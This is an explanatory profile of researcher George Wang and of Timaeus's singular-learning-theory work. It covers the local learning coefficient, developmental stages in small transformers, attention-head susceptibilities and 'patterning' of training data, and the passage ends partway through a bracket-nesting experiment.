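# George Wang on stages of neural network training and what developmental interpretability offers alignment

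## The local learning coefficient and the first case for watching training, 2023

George Wang researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. He did most of his published work at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to alignment. Wang and his co-authors claim that a neural network passes through distinct stages as it trains, and that a geometric quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC) can detect them. Since 2026 they have also claimed that the same mathematics can be used to choose training data that steers which internal structures form.

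Wang's public record consists of joint papers, and talks, essays and forum comments of his own are hard to find. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning publications, lists four papers from 2024 and 2025, two with Wang as first author, and the bibliography of *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists four more. He is also first author on the two papers about steering, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The second gives his affiliation as Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched in June 2026, at first under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). His colleagues wrote the two 2023 posts that explained why this mathematics should matter to alignment.

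### Weights, loss and degeneracy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. In the common stochastic version (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of data. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position.

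The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. In neural networks, many settings can share the lowest loss, unlike in the standard textbook picture of a bowl with one lowest point. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. Only the product matters, so if the right answer is to multiply by 6, then 2 and 3 work as well as 1 and 6, and the lowest points form a curve. This freedom to change the weights without changing the loss is called degeneracy. Singular learning theory (SLT), founded by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

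### Counting the good weights

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses volume to measure how degenerate a particular solution is. Wang is the third of the paper's five authors, and he joined the project after its first preprint.

Start from a local minimum, a setting *w*\* of the weights with no lower loss nearby. Allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance ε, and write V(ε) for the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within it. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, roughly as

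V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases a power of log ε multiplies the right-hand side.) The exponent λ is the LLC.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. With a tolerance ε of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2 long. The flatter valley, w⁴, has more room for good weights and a lower LLC.

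An ordinary bowl has an LLC of d/2, where d is the number of weights. The toy network above has two weights, so a bowl would give it an LLC of 1. Near the weights 2 and 3, its LLC is actually 1/2, because only one direction of movement changes the product. The LLC can therefore be far smaller than the parameter count suggests. It is also the number of extra bits needed to describe the set of good weights each time the tolerance halves. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that its weights don't have to be set as precisely.

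Curvature, an older measure of flatness, can't distinguish some minima that the LLC can. Both w⁴ and w⁶ have zero curvature at their minimum, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible relabelling of the weights. Some curvature-based measures change under such relabelling, so the same network can get different scores depending on how its weights are described.

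Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, implies that λ exists and is always a fraction. In October 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at Resolution had written a computer-checked version of the theorem in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

### Free energy and the prediction of stages

Bayesian statistics connects this geometry to learning. A Bayesian learner ends with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, rather than a single best setting. The posterior probability of each setting is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before the data came in) times exp(−nL), where L is the loss and n is the number of training examples.

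To find the share that goes to the neighbourhood of one solution, add up exp(−nL) over that neighbourhood. Nearly all of the sum comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of those weights scales as (1/n)^λ. The sum is thus roughly exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), with L now the loss at the minimum. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The first term of the free energy, which penalises error, grows much faster with n than the second, which penalises complexity.

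Suppose a network has two available solutions, a simple, rough one with loss 0.110 and LLC 10, and a more accurate, more intricate one with loss 0.100 and LLC 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 179 and 307, and the simple solution has practically all the probability. Each further example adds 0.01 to the accurate solution's advantage in total loss, while its extra complexity penalty, 20 log n, grows ever more slowly. The accurate solution becomes more probable once n passes about 19,800, using natural logarithms. Under the formula, the odds change abruptly, from over 1,000 to 1 for the simple solution at 19,000 examples to over 50,000 to 1 for the accurate one at 21,000.

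In SLT, a phase transition is this kind of shift from one region of weights to another. A series of them would look like development in stages, with the loss falling and the LLC rising at each one. Under the same formula, if the two solutions had equal loss, the one with the lower LLC would have the lower free energy at every sample size, by a margin that grows with log n. Watanabe calls this competition between solutions inside one model internal model selection, and the later work on steering depends on it.

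All this applies to an ideal Bayesian learner given more and more data. A real network follows one path of gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues replaced it with a sampling procedure.

1. Start at the trained weights *w*\* and record the loss there.
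2. Take a step of gradient descent on a random batch of data, with two additions. One is random noise, which pushes the weights away from the minimum. The other is a pull back towards *w*\*, as if by a spring, which keeps the walk in the neighbourhood. This noisy walk is a standard algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
3. Repeat for thousands of steps and note the loss at each. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing. In their main experiments they threw away the first 90%.
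4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at *w*\*, and multiply by n / log n.

The result is the estimated LLC. The estimate is low if moving around near the solution hardly raises the loss. With a million examples, the multiplier n / log n is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an LLC of about 72. The one-weight cases show why this scaling is right. Without the spring, noise of this strength raises a loss of w² by (log n)/(2n) on average and a loss of w⁴ by (log n)/(4n). Multiplying these by n / log n gives the correct LLCs, 1/2 and 1/4.

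Checking the method on large models requires networks whose true LLC is known, and few exist. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear functions between them, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out an exact formula for them. They built more than 500 at random, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values throughout that range. This is good evidence that the sampler works in a degenerate landscape, but weaker evidence about transformers, which have nonlinear parts and no such formula. Even for the linear networks, the comparison is slightly indirect because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, while the estimates were for solutions picked at random.

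They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard dataset of small images. Practitioners know that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum help a network generalise. Each was associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss had fallen to zero in most of these runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

The authors acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The theory assumes that *w*\* is a local minimum, but a network stopped partway through training may not be at one, which is a problem for a tool meant to follow training. The walk can then find lower loss than at its starting point and return a meaningless negative LLC. Poor settings can cause this even at a true minimum. Steps that are too small, or a walk that is too short, give an underestimate, and steps that are too large make the numbers diverge. If the spring is too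 strong, it hides the shape of the landscape. The right settings change with the size of the model. For the ResNet runs, the team removed failed estimates by hand, though it reports that these were rare.

The theory also has a gap, because the definition uses a small ball around *w*\* while the estimator uses a penalty that grows with distance from *w*\*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions, and leave the proof for later. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes the related point that someone has to choose the ball's radius.

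The true LLC is therefore unknown for nearly every network of practical interest, so the estimate can't be calibrated against it. Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between estimates made with the same sampler settings on closely related models. A rise in the estimated LLC from 40 to 72 over one training run may be quite informative, even though a value of 72 means little by itself. Watching for stages requires only such comparisons.

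### The agenda of July 2023 and the founding of Timaeus

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) made the case for using this in alignment. The post, written after a first summit on SLT and alignment, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 12 July 2023. Its other two authors were Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Stan van Wingerden. Mechanistic interpretability, the established approach, usually takes a finished network apart to learn how it computes. Developmental interpretability would study the same structure by watching it form, one phase transition at a time. One of the post's two main examples was the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that together continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Earlier research had found that this circuit appears rather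 suddenly during training.

The modest promise was to detect when a network's structure changes, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and relate it to what the network already contains. Researchers would then know when and where to apply other tools. The more ambitious promise was that developers might prevent misaligned values or a capacity for deception from forming, or stop the training run when the signs appeared. Both promises relied on the conjecture that most of what people loosely call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. Hoogland and colleagues had checked this only in a small toy model, and they allowed six months for "sanity checks" to show whether the project was viable.

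They also listed ways it could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for most of what a network learns, or so frequent that nobody could pick out the important ones. Each might involve most of the network, in which case studying them one by one would save no work. Or the structures might form in transitions, but understanding those structures might not be enough to understand the whole network.

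In the comments, johnswentworth thought the authors had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, which lets an observer extrapolate, so the transitions are where safety problems could arise without warning. Mikhail Samin asked whether one could see a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that in the toy model the learning coefficient changed before the training and test losses did, but he did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

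Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023 with a grant of $142,000. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel were in the core team, and the research agenda came from Murfet. Timaeus hoped to build evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. In the announcement, its founders wrote that the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment.

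A reader asked whether anyone had established such transitions outside toy models. An S-shaped drop in the loss proves little, since it can have other causes. The reply acknowledged that nobody had and proposed a test. If the loss falls from one plateau to another while the LLC rises, the free energy formula implies a Bayesian transition between the two corresponding solutions at some sample size. Wang, by then a research assistant at Timaeus, worked on the first attempt to apply this test to language models. By the time Timaeus reported on that work in February 2024, it had begun to use the term "developmental stages" instead of "phase transitions", because some of the changes it had found were not sudden when measured in training steps.

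## Stages in a small language model, 2024 to 2025

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC of two small transformers throughout training. The preprint appeared in February 2024 and the journal version in 2025. Murfet had the idea of dividing training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. Wang led the coding, experiments and analysis for the language model, and Hoogland led them for a model that learned a mathematical task.

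The language model has about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. It has no MLP layers, which process each position separately in most transformers. Other researchers had already analyzed models of this design and found induction circuits, so the team knew of at least one structure that should form. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

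### Finding the plateaus

The team saved copies of the model during training and estimated the LLC of each, which took about 200 hours on one data-centre GPU. They smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope is at or near zero. These plateaus are the boundaries that divide training into developmental stages.

The idea for this procedure came from the free energy formula. If a Bayesian learner stays in one region of weights, then shifts to another and stays there, its LLC should level off, change and level off again. The researchers expected the LLC of a large network to change more gradually, but still to level off briefly between changes.

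The boundaries depend on how often the team saves the model, how much it smooths the curve and how close to zero a slope must be to count as zero. Once these settings are fixed, a program can find the stages without further human judgement. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know beforehand what the model will learn. Someone still has to work out what changed in each stage, which the team did by separately measuring the model's behaviour and its attention heads.

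| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams and the use of position |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. By about step 900, the model's predictions were close to the best possible from the current token alone. An n-gram can be longer, like the three tokens that make up "Linux" in this model's vocabulary. To predict the last of these, the model has to know which tokens came just before, so it needs information about position. The team tested this by deleting the positional embedding, the part of the input that encodes where each token stands. Before step 900 the deletion had almost no effect on the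 loss, but after that it increased the loss by a growing amount. Over the same period, the model improved much more on the endings of common three- and four-token sequences than on ordinary text at the same positions.

### The induction circuit

In the next two stages the model formed an induction circuit. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the vocabulary splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" comes up again later, "urs" is a good guess for the next token. The circuit makes this guess in two steps:

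1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before each position and adds a record of it there. The position of "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
2. At the new "D", an induction head in the second layer attends to positions whose record matches "D". It finds "urs" and raises the probability of that token.

To measure the two parts, the team ran the model on random sequences of tokens, where knowing English doesn't help. Attention to the previous token rose in two first-layer heads during the third and fourth stages, and attention to the matching position rose in two second-layer heads during the fourth. The model also began to predict the 500th token of a text better relative to the 50th. Comparing the two is a common way to measure in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text.

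The heads had started to connect earlier, during the n-gram stage. The future induction heads began to read from the same internal directions that the future previous-token heads were writing to, before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed. This gives some hope of detecting a structure early, but the team knew which heads to examine because it had already seen the finished circuit.

### A second model that became simpler

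Hoogland's model has about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples. Each sequence contains input-output pairs related by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model has to predict the output for each new input. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model can do well only by inferring it from the earlier pairs.

The LLC curve again had five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the LLC rose by 21.4 as the model learned to guess roughly zero every time, which is the best guess if it ignores the examples. By step 40,000 the model had learned to use the examples, and the LLC had risen by a further 149. It then fell by 12.3 up to step 126,000 and by another 44.1 up to step 320,000, so the model lost about a third of the complexity it had gained. The loss fell only slightly in these two stages, by 0.07 and 0.05. In the last stage the LLC rose by 3.56, and the team found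 no significant change in the model.

While the LLC was falling, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales signals before the output, went to zero. The model's output came to depend on a handful of internal dimensions, which made it insensitive to many of the other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the LLC's fall.

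Existing theory doesn't fully explain a falling LLC. In the usual SLT examples of a transition, the LLC rises. Theories of deep linear networks likewise describe increasingly complex approximations to the data. The free energy formula always favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, so a fall is unsurprising, but the formula doesn't explain why the network went through the more complicated solution first. An explanation might involve the smaller terms the formula omits, or the path gradient descent takes. The authors call a full account an open problem.

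### What the authors claim

Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as "suggestive". They present the two models as case studies and don't claim that other transformers pass through the same stages. They also don't claim to have found every important change, since they expect only large changes to produce plateaus in the LLC of a whole network. They leave the question of whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure to future work.

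*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the preprint, made bolder claims. It said that the existence of stages in more realistic models validated "a major prediction of SLT", and it ended with "We now think this is actually going to work." The preprint used a second method, essential dynamics, which traces the path of the model's outputs during training to find sharp turns. The post warned that some turns could be artefacts, because a random walk produces similar curves. The journal version leaves this method out.

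### Phase transitions or S-curves?

The reader who commented on Timaeus's launch announcement to ask about transitions outside toy models also offered another explanation of S-shaped loss curves, which is that two components may be useful only in combination. While both are weak, improving either one barely helps, so training is slow. As each improves, it makes the other more useful, and progress speeds up until there is little left to gain.

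The toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* behaves this way. With an input of 1, a target of 6 and squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is only 0.12 in size when both weights are 0.01. It is 10 when both are 1, and zero at the solution. The loss therefore falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the network never moves from one valley to another. The reader suspected that induction heads form like this, with no change in the minima of any energy.

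Murfet replied that the Bayesian phase transitions of SLT differ from dynamical ones. In a dynamical transition, one critical point (a place where the landscape is level) influences the path of gradient descent first, and another influences it later. He conceded that the link between the two kinds isn't obvious, and proposed using the test of falling loss and rising LLC to connect them. He also agreed that the reader's two-component examples are dynamical transitions and may well be Bayesian ones too, so both explanations can hold for the same curve.

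The language model's stages only partly fit Murfet's test. The loss fell and the LLC rose in four of the five stages, including the one in which the induction heads formed. Both fell when the previous-token heads formed, so the later solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, and the two-term formula gives no point at which the posterior would switch to it. The same is true of the two stages in which the regression model became simpler.

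The test also depends on the network being near a critical point at each boundary. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* concedes that a language model's loss doesn't pass through a series of plateaus and that its gradients never get close to zero. The post calls the use of the LLC under these conditions "a slight sleight of hand". It tentatively suggests that the landscape is level at these moments if one counts the loss on only part of the data. The journal version suggests instead that the estimator may be measuring some other surface, on which the current weights really are at a critical point. Neither idea has been worked out, so the argument from plateaus to phase transitions is missing a central step.

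The team trained each model five times, with different starting weights and different orders of the data. The first four language-model stages appeared every time, and in three runs the fifth stage split into two. The regression model showed all five stages in every run. The stages are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the repeat runs don't settle whether the two-component explanation is correct, because the order would be stable under it too. An induction head is of little use until a previous-token head exists, and longer n-grams are hard to learn without information about position.

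The team also compared the LLC with curvature, calculated from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two standard summaries of the Hessian showed only one of the regression model's four stage boundaries, and curvature and the LLC sometimes moved in opposite directions. The LLC evidently reflected something that these simpler measures did not, at least in this model. The team did not report the comparison for the language model, where the induction circuit formed.

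The regression model's later stages are hard to explain as S-curves, which account for sudden drops in the loss. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000, the model's LLC fell by 44.1 and many of its weights collapsed, but the loss hardly changed. The study gives good evidence that plateaus in the LLC can mark real changes inside a network, including some that barely show in the loss. It gives much weaker evidence that those changes are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense.

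### Measuring one part of the network

The LLC of a whole network is a single number, so it can show that something changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the measurement to individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer model. Their refined LLC changes the sampling procedure in one or both of two ways:

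- **Weights.** The noisy walk moves only the weights of the chosen head and leaves all others fixed. The result measures how precisely that head's weights must be set, given the rest of the network.
- **Data.** The walk uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the loss on the training data. The result measures how precisely the weights must be set to do well on that kind of data.

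The refined LLCs of a network's parts don't always add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the toy network with weights 2 and 3, fixing either weight leaves an ordinary one-dimensional valley for the other, with an LLC of 1/2. These two LLCs sum to 1, but the LLC of the two weights together is only 1/2.

The data version, by definition, also assumes that no nearby setting of the chosen weights does better on the chosen data. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on mixed text to meet this condition for code alone. As with the LLC of a whole network, Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

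The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. The authors sorted the heads into types by their behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram heads". A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four in this work, sometimes with other tokens in between. Separately, they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the curves alone, and the clusters matched the types. Heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times.

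In the second layer, the heads with higher refined LLCs had generally memorised more multigrams. Those with lower values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. This fits the reading of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a solution. But the match between clusters and types is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has few heads and the multigram type includes every head that didn't fit elsewhere.

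At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC when measured on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had partly specialised in patterns common in code. They checked by ablation, disabling each head in turn and looking at the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher value, more of these tokens involved punctuation, special characters and other syntax. This supports the prediction, though the check consisted largely of inspecting the most extreme examples.

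### The multigram circuit

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to work together. They expected heads to start working together in the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model.

To look for it, they trained a one-layer model and used its predictions as the data for the refined LLC. This data contains only patterns that one layer can learn, so the refined LLC indicates how much each head still encodes about simple multigrams. During the third stage, the value began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. The fall was surprising because ablation showed that these first-layer heads were mainly involved in predicting multigrams throughout training.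 They hypothesized that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer.

Three further results support this:

- **Ablation at two times.** At the end of training, disabling one of the first-layer multigram heads mostly harmed the prediction of closing brackets. A second-layer head specialised in the same task. At step 8,500, disabling the first-layer head had harmed a different set of multigrams, so its role had changed.
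- **Path patching.** The authors replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only where it fed into the second-layer bracket head. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time the hypothesis predicted. On sentences without nesting, it did some harm during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training.
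- **Connections between weights.** A score for how much a later head reads from an earlier one rose during the fourth stage between the multigram heads of the two layers. Over the same period it fell between multigram heads and induction heads.

The patching result is the strongest of these because it intervenes on one specific connection, though it covers only a single second-layer head and an artificial task. The claim that the other multigram heads belong to the same circuit relies more on the connection scores, which show that heads could exchange information but not that the model uses it. The refined LLC indicated where to look, and most of the confirming evidence came from established interpretability methods.

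Wang and colleagues say that many of these results depended on following the model through training. They could not have clustered the heads confidently from final values alone, because the shapes of the curves helped separate the types. At the end of training, the first-layer head in the multigram circuit looks like another head involved with brackets, and only a comparison with step 8,500 shows that it used to do something else. The induction head that leans towards code is a partial exception because the difference on code is still there at the end of training, although Wang and colleagues say the curves made the connection much clearer.

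## From watching development to steering it, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 studies recorded what formed in a network and when, but they didn't try to change it. In February 2025 Wang co-authored a position paper that argued for learning how to do so, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, for instance by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour or training it on people's judgements of its answers. The data shapes the structures that form inside the model, and these determine how it generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs unlike those in training. Two models can do equally well on the training data and still work differently inside, so good test results can't rule out that one of them will behave badly later. The paper concludes that alignment requires understanding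 how data shapes structure and how structure shapes generalisation.

Their main worry comes from the free energy formula. Suppose the training data specifies aligned behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. That solution may be complicated, since human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions. A crude substitute that is right in most cases would be simpler, and a Bayesian learner would prefer it until it had enough data. In the earlier example, where the loss gap was 0.01, the learner switched at about 19,800 examples. If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, the gap might be 0.0001, and the learner would switch at about 3 million.

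As evidence that gradient descent can behave like this, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of transformers that learned linear regression. Training first approached a solution with a lower LLC and later settled on one with a higher LLC. But the first, simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

The authors also answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to make high-pressure ones safe. The comparison shows that theory sometimes becomes necessary, though not that this theory will. The second objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach. They reply that interpretability has already made surprising progress, but concede that the objection is "quite plausible". They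 set two tasks for the field, "learning to read" a model's structure and "learning to write" it.

### Measuring how a model responds to data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which connect the two tasks. A susceptibility measures how much a property of a model's internals responds to a small shift in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

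Let q be the training data and q′ some other data, such as computer code. Replace a small fraction h of the first with the second:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

Now choose a property φ that depends on the weights, and write ⟨φ⟩_h for its average over the posterior that the shifted data would give. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as h rises from zero:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, at h = 0

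Here n is the number of examples and β controls how tightly the posterior concentrates on good weights. A standard result from statistical physics turns this into

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can therefore estimate a susceptibility from the same noisy walk they use for the LLC, without training on the shifted data.

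Baker and colleagues define φ for an attention head as the rise in the loss when only that head's weights change. Its average is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shifts. The new data can be as little as one token in its context.

Suppose the walk visits three settings of a head's weights, where the overall loss has risen by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At the same settings, the loss on one token has risen by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 more than the overall loss. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Disturbing the head raises the loss on this token more than on most, which suggests the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests the head makes the token less likely.

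In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) show how such covariances can reveal hidden structure. They simulated a grid of tiny magnets divided by a wall with one small gap. At some temperatures, a magnet's covariance with its own half of the grid was over 25 times its covariance with the other half, so they could tell from the covariances alone which side of the wall it was on.

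Baker and colleagues tried the method on the small language model with 16 attention heads. They measured every head's susceptibility to a large sample of tokens, then ran principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a table of numbers. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike along it, and it mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it had one sign for the heads in the induction circuit and the opposite sign for all the others. The same happened in four separately trained models. The method thus recovered a known circuit, although the team could recognise it only because earlier work had identified the heads. They name sampling quality as the main limitation, since they don't yet understand how the sampling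 settings affect the results.

### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to draw the same model at four points in training. Each dot is a token in its context, and its position depends on its 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Tokens lie close together if the heads respond to them similarly. The team used UMAP, a program designed to keep neighbouring points together, to fit the 260,000 dots into two or three dimensions.

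The result is a long, thin shape that they call the "rainbow serpent". Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the serpent thickened as tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the rest. The thickening isn't an artefact of the drawing, since the share of variation along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% among those tokens.

The pictures also showed something new, a "spacing fin" that formed when a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens broke away from the body and later rejoined it. Tokens in the fin follow runs of other spacing tokens, and the runs tend to be longer towards its outer edge. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has some structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they can't yet explain how it works. They add that the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokeniser turns many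 single spaces into separate tokens.

All four training runs produced a similar serpent with a fin, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. In two runs, but not the other two, the fin's tokens first broke away from the body. The team studied only one run closely and doesn't know why the runs differed.

UMAP can distort large distances and create false clusters, so the team redrew the pictures with a wide range of settings and dismissed anything that didn't appear in all of them. The fin passed this check, but it isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the serpent's head. Wang and colleagues think the information separating them lies in later components, each of which accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation. Averages computed without UMAP do show the susceptibilities changing with the number of preceding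 spaces, so the difference between these tokens is real, but UMAP makes it look much larger than it is.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), including Wang, ran a clustering algorithm directly on susceptibilities, so their conclusions no longer relied on UMAP. In Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights, the algorithm found 510 clusters that they could interpret, such as one of opening brackets in mathematical functions. Half of these clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, had found in a larger Pythia model.

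### Running the measurement backwards

Wang and Murfet introduced patterning in January 2026. In patterning, researchers choose the structure they want a network to have and work out which training data would produce it, whereas in interpretability they work out the structure of a network that is already trained.

Write μ for a list of measured properties and h for a list of the amounts of each kind of data. For small changes,

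dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each property and a column for each kind of data. To get a desired change dμ, solve for the change in the data:

dh = χ† dμ

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse of χ, which allows something like division by a table that has no ordinary inverse. Many different changes to the data usually have the same effect on μ, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one.

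For example, suppose one property has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two kinds of data, and the aim is to raise it by 1. The equation gives increases of 0.12 and 0.16, because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Adding 0.25 of the second kind alone would also work, but it is a larger change. (Sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the first solution has size 0.2.)

If the data has little influence on a property, the equation requires a large change in the data. But the equation is only reliable for small changes, so Elliott and Murfet call it a "linearized solution". If none of the available data affects the property, patterning can't change it.

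### Suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. The second principal component pairs this circuit with a pattern in the data, so the equation reduces to giving more or less weight to tokens that score strongly on that pattern. Most of these tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers multiplied the loss on the strongest-scoring tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, and trained four models with each weight.

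With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier and copied more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. As a side effect, a weight of 0 also somewhat shifted the heads' responses to word parts, word endings and numbers. In the compared runs, every weight other than 1 gave a higher loss on the original data.

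Unsurprisingly, a model fails to learn a pattern when its training ignores the examples. It is less clear whether the susceptibilities were necessary to find those examples. The team defines an induction pattern as a repeated pair of tokens that is otherwise uncommon, and a short program could mask such pairs directly. Wang and Murfet report no comparison with this simpler method.

In two further experiments, the researchers chose the edits by looking at the serpent. Shortening runs of spaces to a single space broke up the spacing fin. Replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 made a new fin grow. These results support the idea that data shapes structure, but they don't test the equation.

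### Choosing between two rules

The bracket experiment is a better test because the right data is less obvious. Wang and Murfet took the task from another group, Li and colleagues. A small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and has to decide whether they are properly nested. It could learn either of two rules:

- **Nested.** Accept the sequence if all the brackets pair off, each opening one with a later closing one, and none is left over.
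- **Equal-Count.** Accept the sequence if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((()`. Only Equal-Count accepts `())(`, which has equal counts but isn't nested. The training data leaves out all such sequences, so both rules fit it perfectly. After training, the researchers use the omitted sequences as a test. A model that follows Nested rejects them and has accuracy near 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and has accuracy near 0.

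Since the two rules have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's.

1. They took 30 models that Li and colleagues had already trained and measured each model's susceptibility to 1,024 training sequences.
2. They averaged the results for the three models with the highest test accuracy and for the three with the lowest, and subtracted one average from the other.
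3. They inspected the sequences with the largest differences and found two types. "Almost nested" sequences are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones.
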